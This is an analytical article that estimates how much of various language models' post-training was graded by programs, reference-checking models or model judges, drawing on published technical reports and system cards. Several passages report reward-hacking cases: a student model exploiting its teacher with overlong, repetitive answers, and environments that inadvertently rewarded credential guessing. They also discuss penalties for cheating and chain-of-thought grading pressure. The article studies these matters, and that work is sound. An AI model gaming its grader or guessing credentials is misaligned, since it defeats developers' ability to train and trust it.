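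The method's error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow a stage, so the effects of early stages are the hardest to estimate. It is not yet known whether the method works for large models. Like any removal effect, the result can't serve as a single grader share, but it is closer to what an auditor wants to know about a particular fault.

### Judges that never give a reward

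A model can also shape training as a judge that selects which examples the student trains on. Examples it accepts get a weight of 1 in the supervised loss, and examples it rejects get 0. If the student generated the examples, this is the same as a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. But every formula for grader share leaves the judge out, because there is no reinforcement learning episode.

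*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes several such filters. To teach Super to analyze video with tools, NVIDIA had another model, Kimi K2.6, write demonstrations. A program checked structured answers against the references. Kimi K2.6 itself judged whether other free-form answers were equivalent to the reference, and its stated confidence had to be at least 0.90. These and other filters left 14,169 demonstrations.

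In an earlier stage, Gemma 4 translated English documents into Indian languages and scored its own translations from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept those that scored at least 75 and had the model rewrite and recheck the rest. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model may favor its own translations.

Judges can also influence the choice of checkpoint. NVIDIA used accuracy on three benchmarks, including BabyVision, to guide its choice of checkpoint for Super's vision tool-use teacher. In NVIDIA's evaluation of the finished model on BabyVision, GPT-4o-mini extracted or graded the free-form answers. If NVIDIA used the same setup to choose the checkpoint, a judge influenced which version of the teacher was used to train Super, without giving a reward.

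A pipeline report should list these judges separately, with the number of candidates each one examined and accepted, because a filter that accepts 5% of its candidates has far more influence on what the student learns to copy than one that accepts 99%.

### What the order of stages changes

Even a perfect set of stage weights would lose the order of the stages. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin and colleagues tested how much the order matters, as part of a larger comparison of prompts and rewards. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources:

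- **Math:** competition problems from the MATH dataset
- **Web:** questions with reference answers, mostly on science and engineering, but also on business, economics and history
- **Chat:** open-ended requests from the UltraFeedback dataset

The rewards came from verification or from a reward model. For math, a program compared the final answer with the reference answer. For web questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made the comparison, so it counts as a reference-based model grader even though the paper calls it a verifier. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and scored whole responses without a reference answer.

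Each stage ran for 60 PPO steps of 1,024 episodes each, with one response per prompt. The sequential runs had two full stages. In the joint runs, half the prompts were chat and half were math or web. When a joint run combined verification with the reward model, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verification scale.

The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. MATH500 tests math and HumanEval tests programming. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares chat responses with those of a reference model. "RM" stands for reward model.

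| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math, program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math, RM | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, answer-checking model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, RM | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, RM | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Joint: math, program + chat, RM | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
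| Joint: math + chat, both RM | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Joint: web, answer-checking model + chat, RM | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Math, program, then chat, RM | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, RM, then math, program | 80.4 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web, answer-checking model, then chat, RM | 80.0 | 82.3 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, RM, then web, answer-checking model | 79.6 | 85.4 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

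Math and programming scores depended little on the prompts or the grader. Training on chat with the reward model raised MATH500 almost as much as training on math with the answer checker, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Chat quality, however, improved most with the reward model, and more so when the prompts were more open-ended. The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower chat scores but still ranked chat training well ahead of training with verification.

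The joint runs on math and chat isolate the effect of changing the grader for half the prompts. Grading the math half with the answer checker instead of the reward model halved the reward model's share of episodes. The MATH500 score rose by 2.4 points, AlpacaEval 2 fell by 7.5 and Arena-Hard barely changed. Repeating one joint run with a different random seed changed none of these scores by more than 2.1 points, so the MATH500 difference is close to the noise.

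In every sequential run, the reward model graded half the episodes and half the steps, so reversing the order changed the models but not the grader shares. Training on web questions and then chat gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 50.1, while the reverse order gave 60.4. With math and chat, the model that trained on math first scored 2.8 points higher on MATH500 and 3.4 points lower on AlpacaEval 2. The models that finished with chat had lower AlpacaEval 2 scores than those that started with it, so the last stage did not simply dominate.

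The effect of a stage also depended on what came before it, so no fixed weight per stage can describe it. The chat stage raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 56.9 points when applied to the untrained model, but by only 18.9 after the math stage. The math stage raised the score by 25.6 points when it came first and lowered it by 9.0 when it came after chat.

The sequential runs did better than the joint runs on most of these benchmarks, but they also had twice as many steps and twice as many prompts. The experiment is good evidence that order matters, but it doesn't show that separate stages are better than one mixed stage.

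### Learning from teachers trained on rewards

Some developers use multi-teacher distillation to avoid this dependence on order. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives it as one reason for training separate experts in code, math, knowledge and instruction following and then combining them in one student. The student writes a response, and the teacher for that subject calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of token $y_t$, given the text $c_t$ before it, is

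$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_S$ the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.10. No verifier or reward model scores the response.

The teacher is a trained model that scores the student's output, so by a literal classification, distillation is 100% model-judged. That figure is worth reporting because students can exploit their teachers. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. On competition math, 99.4% of the trained student's responses ran into the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, compared with 2.1% and 0% of the teacher's own responses. Yet the teacher gave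 high scores to the student's overlong, repetitive responses.

However, the 100% figure does not show which graders shaped the teachers. For that, an analyst can calculate an inherited share:

$$\text{inherited share}_k = \sum_T d_T \,\text{share}_{k,T}$$

Here $d_T$ is the fraction of distillation prompts that go to teacher $T$, and $\text{share}_{k,T}$ is grader type $k$'s share of that teacher's reinforcement learning. If the student and teacher start from the same checkpoint, the initial advantages reflect only what the teacher learned after that checkpoint, so the calculation should leave out graders from earlier stages.

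A student can inherit something from a grader without seeing correct answers. According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher trained with reinforcement learning on math could improve a student even on problems the teacher always failed, while a teacher without that extra training was ineffective even on problems it always solved. An analyst therefore can't measure inheritance by counting the teacher's correct answers.

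### Tracing Nemotron 3.5 Super

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super in this way, as it had Nemotron 3 Ultra. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning with both verifiers and reward models, NVIDIA branched off specialized teachers and then distilled them back into the 120-step model.

The reasoning teacher trained for 80 more steps, with 256 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Each batch was 90% science, 5% math and 5% competitive programming. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the reference-based grader for science and math, which made up 95% of this teacher's episodes, and tests graded the code.

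The alignment teacher learned mainly from a generative reward model that compared each response with a fixed response from Gemma 4. The reward was the average of the model's scores on separate criteria. In Ultra's training, a generative reward model instead compared the responses to a prompt with one another.

The table shows how the first distillation stage divided its prompts, and what each teacher adds to the narrow and broad shares.

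| Teacher | Share of prompts | Graders in the teacher's own training | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 35% | Executable terminal and software tasks; search graders unspecified | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning | 25% | Answer-checking model 95%, tests 5% | 0% | 23.75% |
| Alignment | 20% | Mainly a generative reward model | 20% | 20% |
| Vision tool use | 15% | Correctness of multiple-choice and numerical answers | 0% | 0% |
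| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | No training of its own | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | 43.75% |

The inherited share of model-judged training is therefore about 20%, or about 44% if model-checked answers count as model-judged. Tests of the reasoning teacher's code contribute only 1.25%.

Both totals depend on assumptions about the agentic and alignment teachers. If a judge graded a third of the agentic teacher's episodes, for example in its search tasks, both totals would rise by about 12 points. The alignment teacher's training also included a small length penalty and a strategy for teaching it when not to answer. If programs determined a quarter of its rewards, both totals would fall by 5 points.

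The totals also leave out the second distillation stage, which used different proportions: 30% alignment, 20% vision tool use, 20% vision reasoning, 20% video and 10% a frozen copy of the first-stage model. Programs graded the video teacher, and answer-matching verifiers graded the vision-reasoning teacher. If the frozen copy again counts as zero, the inherited share is 30% by either definition. NVIDIA ran 30 steps of 512 responses in the first stage and 40 steps of 1,024 prompts in the second. With one response per prompt in both stages, weighting by responses gives a combined inherited share of 27% by the narrow definition and 34% by the broad one.

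Even this weighting may overstate the second stage, because NVIDIA softened the teachers' signal. It replaced each teacher's probability with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, so no advantage could fall below about −0.22. If a teacher gave a token one-tenth of the student's probability, the token's advantage was −0.20 instead of −2.30. NVIDIA also raised the learning rate by 50%, which partly offsets the weaker signal.

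### Prompt shares and influence

Prompt shares only weakly indicate how much a student learns from each teacher. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained students with separate teachers for math, code and instruction following. With equal weights, the instruction-following teacher supplied 94% of the initial gradient in a 4-billion-parameter student. Its advantages varied much more from token to token than the math teacher's. With responses of up to 16,384 tokens, the students at all three model sizes did not improve at math. Rescaling each subject's advantages toward a common spread raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.4 points, with the largest gains in math.

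*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that response length also affects how much each prompt counts. Its student's average response ranged from 1,100 tokens for perception tasks to 5,500 for general reasoning, so a mean over all tokens would give a reasoning prompt about five times the weight of a perception prompt. The paper instead averages within each response, then over each teacher's prompts, and finally over teachers. NVIDIA's published formula for Super sums the update over all the tokens in a response. If the training code does the same, long agentic responses count for more than their 35% share of prompts.

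Liang and colleagues also measured how much of the teachers' improvement reached the student. With six teachers and the same pool of candidate prompts, a basic method recovered 30% of the teachers' average gain over the original student, and their full method recovered 97%. The basic method lowered the student's score on agentic tasks from 72.9 to 69.3. The inherited share is the same for both methods, because it depends on the teachers' training and not on how much of it the student absorbed. The full method also used a judge, which gave no reward but helped select prompts that a teacher handled better than the student.

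### Why stages need separate figures

A single percentage for Nemotron 3.5 Super would depend mostly on a number that NVIDIA has not published. The table assumes that the main stage's batch size of 8,192 is measured in episodes, as in NVIDIA's guide to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

| Stage | Steps | Responses | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reinforcement learning | 120 | 983,040 | Unknown | Unknown |
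| First distillation | 30 | 15,360 | 20% inherited | 44% inherited |
| Second distillation | 40 | 40,960 | 30% inherited | 30% inherited |

Distillation accounts for 37% of the steps but only 5% of the responses. If a judge graded 10% of the main stage, the narrow share for the whole pipeline would be about 16% by steps and 11% by responses. Neither weighting reflects that distillation gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives one reward per episode. Adding the teachers' own episodes to the total would not fix this, because those episodes trained other models and influenced Super only through distillation.

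A single percentage can still be useful for comparing many models, as long as the analyst applies one rule to all of them and states it. But readers can't recover the separate stage figures from that percentage, and they need those figures to apply a different rule or to see how the mix changed from one stage to the next. For example, the narrow share rose from 20% to 30% between Super's two distillation stages.

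## Reports that give numbers from which a share can be computed

An outsider can calculate inherited shares for Nemotron 3.5 Super only because NVIDIA published how it divided prompts among the teachers. Developers more often publish how many prompts they collected for each kind of task. Anyone who knows what graded each task can compute a grader share from these counts, but that share describes the collected prompts and may differ from the share in training.

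Developers have published such figures for seven models, in different forms. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists its training prompts and the method that checks them. DeepSeek has published a list of prompts by subject for DeepSeek-R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number of steps that used reward models. The phone maker vivo counts its prompts by subject in *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). The Chinese AI company StepFun gives batch sizes for three kinds of task in *Step 3.5 Flash*, and the Korean company Motif Technologies describes the graders of six separate runs in *Motif 3* (2026). NVIDIA gives task counts in *Nemotron 3 Nano* and the batch proportions of one teacher in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

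None of these developers states a grader share, so every share in the table is calculated from the counts they published. The table is not a complete survey, so other developers may also have published usable counts.

| Model | Date | Stage | Unit disclosed | Verifier | Reference-based model grader | Model judge | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | Final reinforcement learning stage | Prompts | 100% | 0% | 0% | Nothing for this stage |
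| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025, later revised | All reinforcement learning data | Prompts | 55% | 0% | 45% | How often each prompt came up |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025, later revised | Second reinforcement learning stage | Steps | At least 76% | 0% | At most 24% | The mix in the last 400 steps |
| BlueLM-2.5-3B | Jul 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Prompts | About 76%, inferred from task types | Unknown | Unknown | The grader of each task type |
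| Nemotron 3 Nano | Dec 2025 | First reinforcement learning stage | Tasks | At most 96% | Unknown | About 4% | The ratio between domains |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Feb 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Prompts and episodes per round | Unknown | Unknown | 44–56% of episodes, if all task types ran equally often | How often each task type ran |
| Motif 3 | Aug 2026 | Six specialist teachers | Runs | 1 of 6 | Unclear | At least 2 of 6 | Prompts and steps per run |
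| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Oct 2026 | Reasoning teacher | Prompts per batch | 5% | 95% | 0% | The mix in the main stage |

### The arithmetic behind the table

The next table separates what each developer states from what follows by calculation.

| Source of the figures | Stated | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | 14,973 math and 14,973 instruction-following prompts, all with program checks | 29,946 ÷ 29,946 = 100% verifier |
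| DeepSeek's list of prompts | 26,000 math, 17,000 code, 22,000 science, 15,000 logic, 66,000 general | 66 ÷ 146 = 45% judge |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 1,700 steps, with preference-based rewards in the last 400 | 400 ÷ 1,700 = 24% judge at most |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* | 50,000 math, 30,000 code, 15,000 science, 30,000 instruction following, 20,000 mobile services | (50 + 30 + 30) ÷ 145 = 76% verifier |
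| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | About 350,000 tasks, 15,000 of them in environments with a judge | 15 ÷ 350 = 4.3% judge |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 256 × 16 reasoning, 512 × 8 human preference and 128 × 8 tool-use episodes | 4,096 ÷ 9,216 = 44%, or 5,120 ÷ 9,216 = 56% with all tool use |
| *Motif 3* | Six reinforcement learning runs, each with its own graders | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% program only, 2 ÷ 6 = 33% judge |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 90% science, 5% math, 5% coding | 90 + 5 = 95% checked by a model |

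The BlueLM figure is the least certain because vivo lists subjects but not graders. The figure is based on the assumption that programs graded math, code and instruction following. This is plausible for instruction following because vivo wrote those prompts using IFEval's format rules, which a program can check. If programs also matched the science answers against reference answers, the verifier share would be 86%. The mobile service tasks could have had any kind of grader.

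The judge's share for Nemotron 3 Nano also depends on which version of the data an analyst counts. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the training blend NVIDIA released has 93,244 tasks. That is about a quarter of the number in the technical report. The study used the blend's six single-turn subsets, which cover multiple-choice science, two sets of math problems, instruction following, structured output and programming. These subsets include neither of the environments that the technical report describes as judged, so an analyst who worked from them would put the judge's share at zero.

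Motif Technologies deliberately used separate training runs because its tasks fall into 13 domains whose graders differ greatly in speed and in how much their rewards vary, and it did not want to mix unrelated rewards in one run. Outcome checks specific to each task grade the terminal tasks, and model judges grade the workplace documents and the chat responses. The math run and the code-and-science run use programs where possible and a model otherwise. In the remaining run, on long documents and knowing when not to answer, a model sorts answers into four grades, and it is unclear whether that model uses a reference answer. The last three of the six runs therefore have no clear place in the table.

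A share of runs is also a very rough measure, because each run counts as one sixth even though one may have had many times as many episodes as another. Motif Technologies used between 256 and 1,152 episodes per step, depending on the domain, and the number of steps varied too.

The share of each grader type can't be computed from a total without a breakdown by grader. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports about 200,000 prompts in the first reinforcement learning phase of the Solar Open model, with Korean problems making up about half of the science and math category. These figures are enough to estimate a language share but not a grader share. The code tasks in that phase combine test results with scores for style and efficiency, so an analyst would also need to know the weights.

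### Tülu 3: programs only

Ai2 introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" with Tülu 3, and used the method for the last stage of training. Half of the prompts are math problems from the standard datasets GSM8K and MATH. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known answer. The other half are instructions with added constraints, and each type of constraint has its own checking function. A correct response earns 10 points and any other earns 0. A program also applies a 10-point penalty to any response that doesn't finish.

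Every grader in this stage is a program, so the verifier share is 100% whether measured in prompts, episodes, tokens or gradient. Only shares of 0% and 100% don't depend on the unit. Tülu 3's row is therefore the most certain in the table, even though Ai2 doesn't report token or episode counts by task.

The figure depends on where the stage begins. Before that stage, Ai2 trained the model on human-style preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. DPO generates no episodes and gives no rewards, so whatever chose the better response in each pair has no grader share.

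Ai2 also tried training a reward model on the preferences and then using PPO instead of DPO. The two methods reached similar average scores, but PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one. The settings for PPO with the reward model call for 300,000 episodes, against 100,000 for the stage with program graders. If Ai2 had used PPO with these settings for the preference stage of the final model, the reward model would have graded 75% of all episodes. Ai2 chose DPO mainly because it needed less compute, so the 100% share for program graders is a poor measure of how much preferences shaped the finished model.

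Preferences also affected the final stage, because Ai2 started PPO's value model, the network that predicts the expected reward, from a general reward model trained on preferences. The reward model therefore helped to set the advantages at the start of the stage, although it gave no rewards. Its influence should fade as the value model learns to predict the programs' rewards.

Ai2 generated more than 66,000 preference pairs from instructions with constraints, then ran its checking functions on the preferred response in each pair. Only about 26,000 of the preferred responses met the constraints. The pairs trained the model to favor the response that was better overall, but a verifier would have given most of those responses no reward.

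The 100,000 episodes amount to about 3.3 passes over the prompts. Ai2 examined checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that did best on its development tests, so the released model may have trained on fewer episodes. In a run with mixed graders, choosing an earlier checkpoint could change the share, especially if the developer added one grader late.

### DeepSeek-R1: a large judged portion

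DeepSeek-R1 has a much larger judged portion, at least in the reported numbers. Its 66,000 general prompts cover writing, editing, factual questions and role-playing, and two reward models score them, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The remaining prompts all have program graders.

DeepSeek chose reasoning tasks that a program could grade. All 22,000 science questions are multiple choice, so the program only has to match a letter. The math set leaves out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, and every logic problem can be checked automatically. These choices explain the zero in the reference-based column. If the science questions had asked for free-form answers, DeepSeek would probably have needed a model to compare those answers with the references.

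Even the prompt count is not exact. DeepSeek's summary lists 17,000 programming problems and 66,000 general questions. DeepSeek also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing problems and 12,000 questions on harmlessness, but it is unclear whether the summary already includes them. The judge's share of prompts is between 43% and 49%, depending on which of them it includes.

The bug-fixing problems may have had little effect. DeepSeek says it did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because testing the solutions took too long.

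A bigger problem is that the judged prompts were used only in the last 400 steps of the second stage. If every prompt in those steps was a general one, the judge's share of the stage would be 24%, which is the upper limit. If the mix in those steps matched the prompt list, the share would be 45% of that, or 11%. Both figures are far below the 45% computed from the prompt list. The share for the whole pipeline would be lower still, because the first reinforcement learning stage focused on reasoning.

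The batch size leads to the same conclusion. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step in the first stage and kept most of that stage's settings for the second. At that rate, 400 steps use 12,800 questions, which is less than a fifth of the 66,000 general prompts. The model would then never have trained on most of the judged prompts in the list during this stage.

Programs also supplied part of the reward in the judged episodes. DeepSeek's formula for the general tasks adds a format reward to the reward model's score, and all tasks get a further reward for the proportion of words in the target language. The 45% and 24% figures assign each episode to its main grader. Splitting the reward by weight would lower both figures, but that requires knowing how the reward model's scores compare in scale with the other two rewards.

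A small share did not mean a small change in the model. Scores before and after the second stage were:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The largest gains were in chat, which the reward models graded for less than a quarter of the steps. DeepSeek attributes the small gains in math and code to the extensive reasoning training in earlier stages. The comparison covers all 1,700 steps, so it cannot show how much of the chat improvement came from the last 400. Both chat benchmarks also use a model as the judge, so part of the gain could reflect preferences that the judges share with the reward models.

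### Step 3.5 Flash: an agentic pipeline

StepFun built Step 3.5 Flash to work as an agent that writes code, uses tools and searches the web. The company first used reinforcement learning to train expert models in areas such as math, code, tool use and human preference. The experts then generated training examples for a single general model, which StepFun also trained with reinforcement learning. A complete account would give the share of each grader type for every expert and for the general model.

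The reward system has a branch for verifiable tasks, a branch for non-verifiable ones, and separate rewards for agent tasks such as search.

In the verifiable branch, programs check logic, instruction following and code, and code can earn partial credit for passing some of its tests. For science and math questions, the language model gpt-oss-120b compares the response with a reference answer. Its instructions also require it to check each step of the reasoning and reject a response that contains an error, even if the final answer is right. Where the rules do not cover a case, it has to decide whether the student really knows how to solve the problem.

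The StepFun grader therefore has much more discretion than a reference-based model grader and arguably belongs with the model judges, although StepFun calls it a verifier. Classifying it as a judge could mean that every science and math question counts in the narrow share as well as the broad one. StepFun used a model because, over 450 training steps on an internal model, model-based checking gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based math checker.

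In the non-verifiable branch, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs a confidence score. StepFun converts the score into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry model. In its usual form, a response that leads by $s$ points has a win rate of

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

An even match with the fixed reference gives a reward of 0.50, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Leads of four and five points give 0.982 and 0.993, so one more point adds only about a twentieth as much reward there. As a model's lead over the reference grows, its rewards cluster near 1. This could lower the judge's weight during training, because StepFun's published formulas compute the advantage as the reward minus a value model's prediction and don't divide by a group's standard deviation.

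The reward model also lowers its confidence score for long responses. Because this penalty is part of the judge's score, an outsider cannot tell how much of a reward difference comes from length. In NVIDIA's training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, by contrast, the length penalty has its own coefficient, which an analyst can list separately. Responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get no reward.

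While training the reward model that acts as the judge, StepFun also added a second model, MetaRM, that lowers the reward when the judge picks the right response for bad reasons. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning on an internal model, a judge trained this way gave results 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark. MetaRM never scores the general model's responses, so it has no grader share.

For agent tasks, a language model scores search results by whether they contain the right entities. A judge grades research reports against a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that "partially satisfied" verdicts often didn't match expert preferences, so it converts the three verdicts into two reward values. StepFun reports that this gave a clearer signal and faster convergence. It also makes ties between reports more likely. For example, five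 equally weighted criteria allow only 6 possible totals instead of 11.

### What StepFun's numbers do and don't cover

The most detailed data table in *Step 3.5 Flash* covers only the first stage of supervised fine-tuning, with 870,687 samples and 7.23 billion tokens broken down by domain. No grader scored those samples as reinforcement learning episodes, so the table can't be used to compute a grader share. Each domain's share also depends on the measure used. Search-agent data, for example, is 2.3% of the samples, 6.9% of the tokens and 8.75% of what StepFun calls the corpus contribution.

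For reinforcement learning, StepFun gives the size of each round of generation:

| Task type | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Episodes | Share of prompts | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 29% | 44% |
| Human preference | 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 57% | 44% |
| Tool use | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 14% | 11% |

The two share columns assume that the three types ran equally often. StepFun doesn't state whether the types shared a batch or ran separately, or how many rounds each had. It drew each batch from different domains with preset probabilities, but doesn't give them. If reasoning had five rounds for every one that each of the other types had, human preference would fall from 44% of episodes to 16%.

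Even under the equal assumption, the judge's share of human preference tasks is larger by prompts than by episodes, because each reasoning prompt has twice as many responses. Counting all tool-use episodes as judged raises the episode share from 44% to 56%. The true share under this assumption could be higher if the science and math grader also counts as a judge.

The share would be different again if measured by compute. In StepFun's early system for training search agents, about 5% of the samples used about 80% of the generation compute. A few very long searches could therefore largely determine the share of compute while barely affecting the share of episodes.

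Two details of the training method complicate the count. If a response reaches the length limit, StepFun replaces its reward with the value model's estimate of how well it would have done, so a trained model supplies the reward even on a task that normally has a program grader. StepFun reports that training stayed stable with as many as 20% of responses cut off, so this could affect a large part of a batch. The method also discards whole episodes whose probabilities differ too much between the generation software and the training software. A complete list of generated episodes would therefore not give each grader type's share of the episodes used in training without a count of the discarded episodes by grader type.

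### Which units developers report

Six of the eight rows in the disclosure table use prompts or tasks as the unit, and the other two use steps and runs. None of the reinforcement learning figures is in tokens or gradient contribution. StepFun does give token counts, but for supervised data. The choice of units is understandable, since a developer knows the size of its datasets before training starts but would have to log the run to know the other quantities.

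A dataset's share of the available examples can differ widely from its share of the prompts used in training. NVIDIA trained its vision-reasoning teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super on a first set of 16,090 examples for 114 steps and a second set of 13,848 for 20 steps. At 256 prompts per step, that makes 29,184 prompts from the first set and 5,120 from the second. The second set therefore had 46% of the examples but supplied only 15% of the prompts used in training. Programs graded both sets, so the difference does not affect the verifier share here. If a judge had graded the second set, the judge's share would have been 46% by dataset size or 15% by prompts used in training.

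Batch proportions avoid this problem, and they are available for the same model's reasoning teacher. NVIDIA prepared 25,600 examples for the teacher and kept the checkpoint from step 80, after it had trained on 20,480 of them. Because every batch had the same proportions, stopping early did not change the share.

Some published proportions concern only part of a reward. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA reports that 2% of the prompts, and later 1%, asked for low-effort reasoning, with a reward that depended on the length of the response as well as its correctness. These figures show how often this length adjustment applied, but an analyst can't tell how often a judge graded the model because NVIDIA does not give the number of tasks in each environment.

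### Whether a trend is visible

From top to bottom, the judge's column of the disclosure table lists 0%, 45%, 4%, about half, a third, and 0%. These figures describe different stages in different units, so they don't show a rise and fall in the use of judges. The judge's share can vary as much within one model as between two. For DeepSeek-R1, it is 45% of prompts but perhaps 11% of the second stage's episodes.

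Counting episodes instead of prompts could reverse the order of two models. The share of prompts graded by a judge is about ten times as large for DeepSeek-R1 as for Nemotron 3 Nano. But if DeepSeek's last 400 steps had the same mix as its prompt list, and NVIDIA divided its batches equally among its seven domains, the judge would grade 11% of episodes in DeepSeek-R1's second stage and 15% in Nemotron 3 Nano's first. Both assumptions may be false, but the published counts don't rule them out.

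Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences, but not all. NVIDIA described nine environments for the main stage of Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025 and 21 for Nemotron 3 Super in April 2026. The two counts use roughly the same unit, so they indicate an increase in variety. They do not show whether judges graded a larger share of the training, because NVIDIA published task counts only for Nano.

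The descriptions of graders show a shift from letter matching to language models more clearly than the numbers do. DeepSeek graded its science questions by matching letters, and so did NVIDIA for at least the listed science tasks of Nemotron 3 Nano. In 2026, StepFun and NVIDIA used language models to check science and math answers, for Step 3.5 Flash and for the reasoning teacher of Nemotron 3.5 Super. If other developers did the same, the broad share of model grading would rise, while the narrow share could stay the same. A report that divides tasks only into verifiable and non-verifiable would show no change.

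Four models from three companies are weak evidence for a general shift toward model judges, and even NVIDIA has not shifted entirely. It trained its video teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super on multiple-choice questions and object tracking, and chose to grade both with fixed programs rather than a model judge.

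## Reports that describe graders but give no proportions

None of the seven models with usable counts comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's safety and abilities, and these mention rewards and graders. Some kinds of statement narrow down a grader type's share of the training mix more than others.

| Kind of statement | Example wording | Judge's share |
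|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "We used reinforcement learning" | 0–100% |
| Existence | "We also used a judge" | Above 0% |
| Ordering | "Mostly verifiable rewards" | Below 50%, in an unknown unit |
| Bound | "We used a judge only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps" | At most 24% of steps |

### What developers have stated

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, came out on September 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3. OpenAI released a newer model in November and described it in a launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The table sorts statements from these three documents and two from the open-model reports discussed earlier.

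| Statement | Developer and date | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Models are "trained to reason through reinforcement learning" | OpenAI, September 2026 | Nothing |
| Training aimed at better slides, spreadsheets and documents | OpenAI, November 2026 | Nothing |
| "our grading during reinforcement learning" | OpenAI, September 2026 | Existence of grading, type unknown |
| Training "does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions" | OpenAI, September 2026 | Existence of a penalty, type unknown |
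| "no significant direct CoT grading pressures" | OpenAI, September 2026 | A bound, but on what the graders score |
| Crowd workers do "preference selection" | Anthropic, September 2026 | Existence of human comparisons, use unknown |
| Some computer-use environments "inadvertently rewarded credential guessing" | Anthropic, September 2026 | Existence of rewards for computer use, grader unknown |
| The alignment teacher of Nemotron 3.5 Super learned mainly from a generative reward model | NVIDIA, October 2026 | An ordering within one teacher |
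| No learned reward models for reasoning tasks | DeepSeek, January 2025 | A bound of 0% within reasoning |

The first statement also appears in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, a model earlier than GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI lists its grading during reinforcement learning among the things it improved to make Astra better aligned. Since the sentence stayed the same even though the grading changed, matching descriptions in two cards are not evidence that the models were trained with the same mix of grader types.

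The penalty for cheating could come from either kind of grader. A program could detect the cheating by looking for a forbidden command, or a model could detect it by reading the whole transcript.

OpenAI's statement about "CoT", the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers, is more informative but easy to misread. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that training put no significant direct pressure on this text. This limits what the graders could have scored but doesn't show which types of grader OpenAI used. The statement would still be true if model judges had graded every episode but scored only the answers and actions.

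OpenAI may well have used a model judge, since no simple program can check whether a slide looks good. But the launch post doesn't show that it did, because OpenAI could also have trained the model to imitate good slides through supervised fine-tuning, which needs no grader.

The training summary in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" toward the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave, but it doesn't name any graders. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between this summary and earlier ones. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, listed training data and methods as undisclosed for the previous version, Fable 5.

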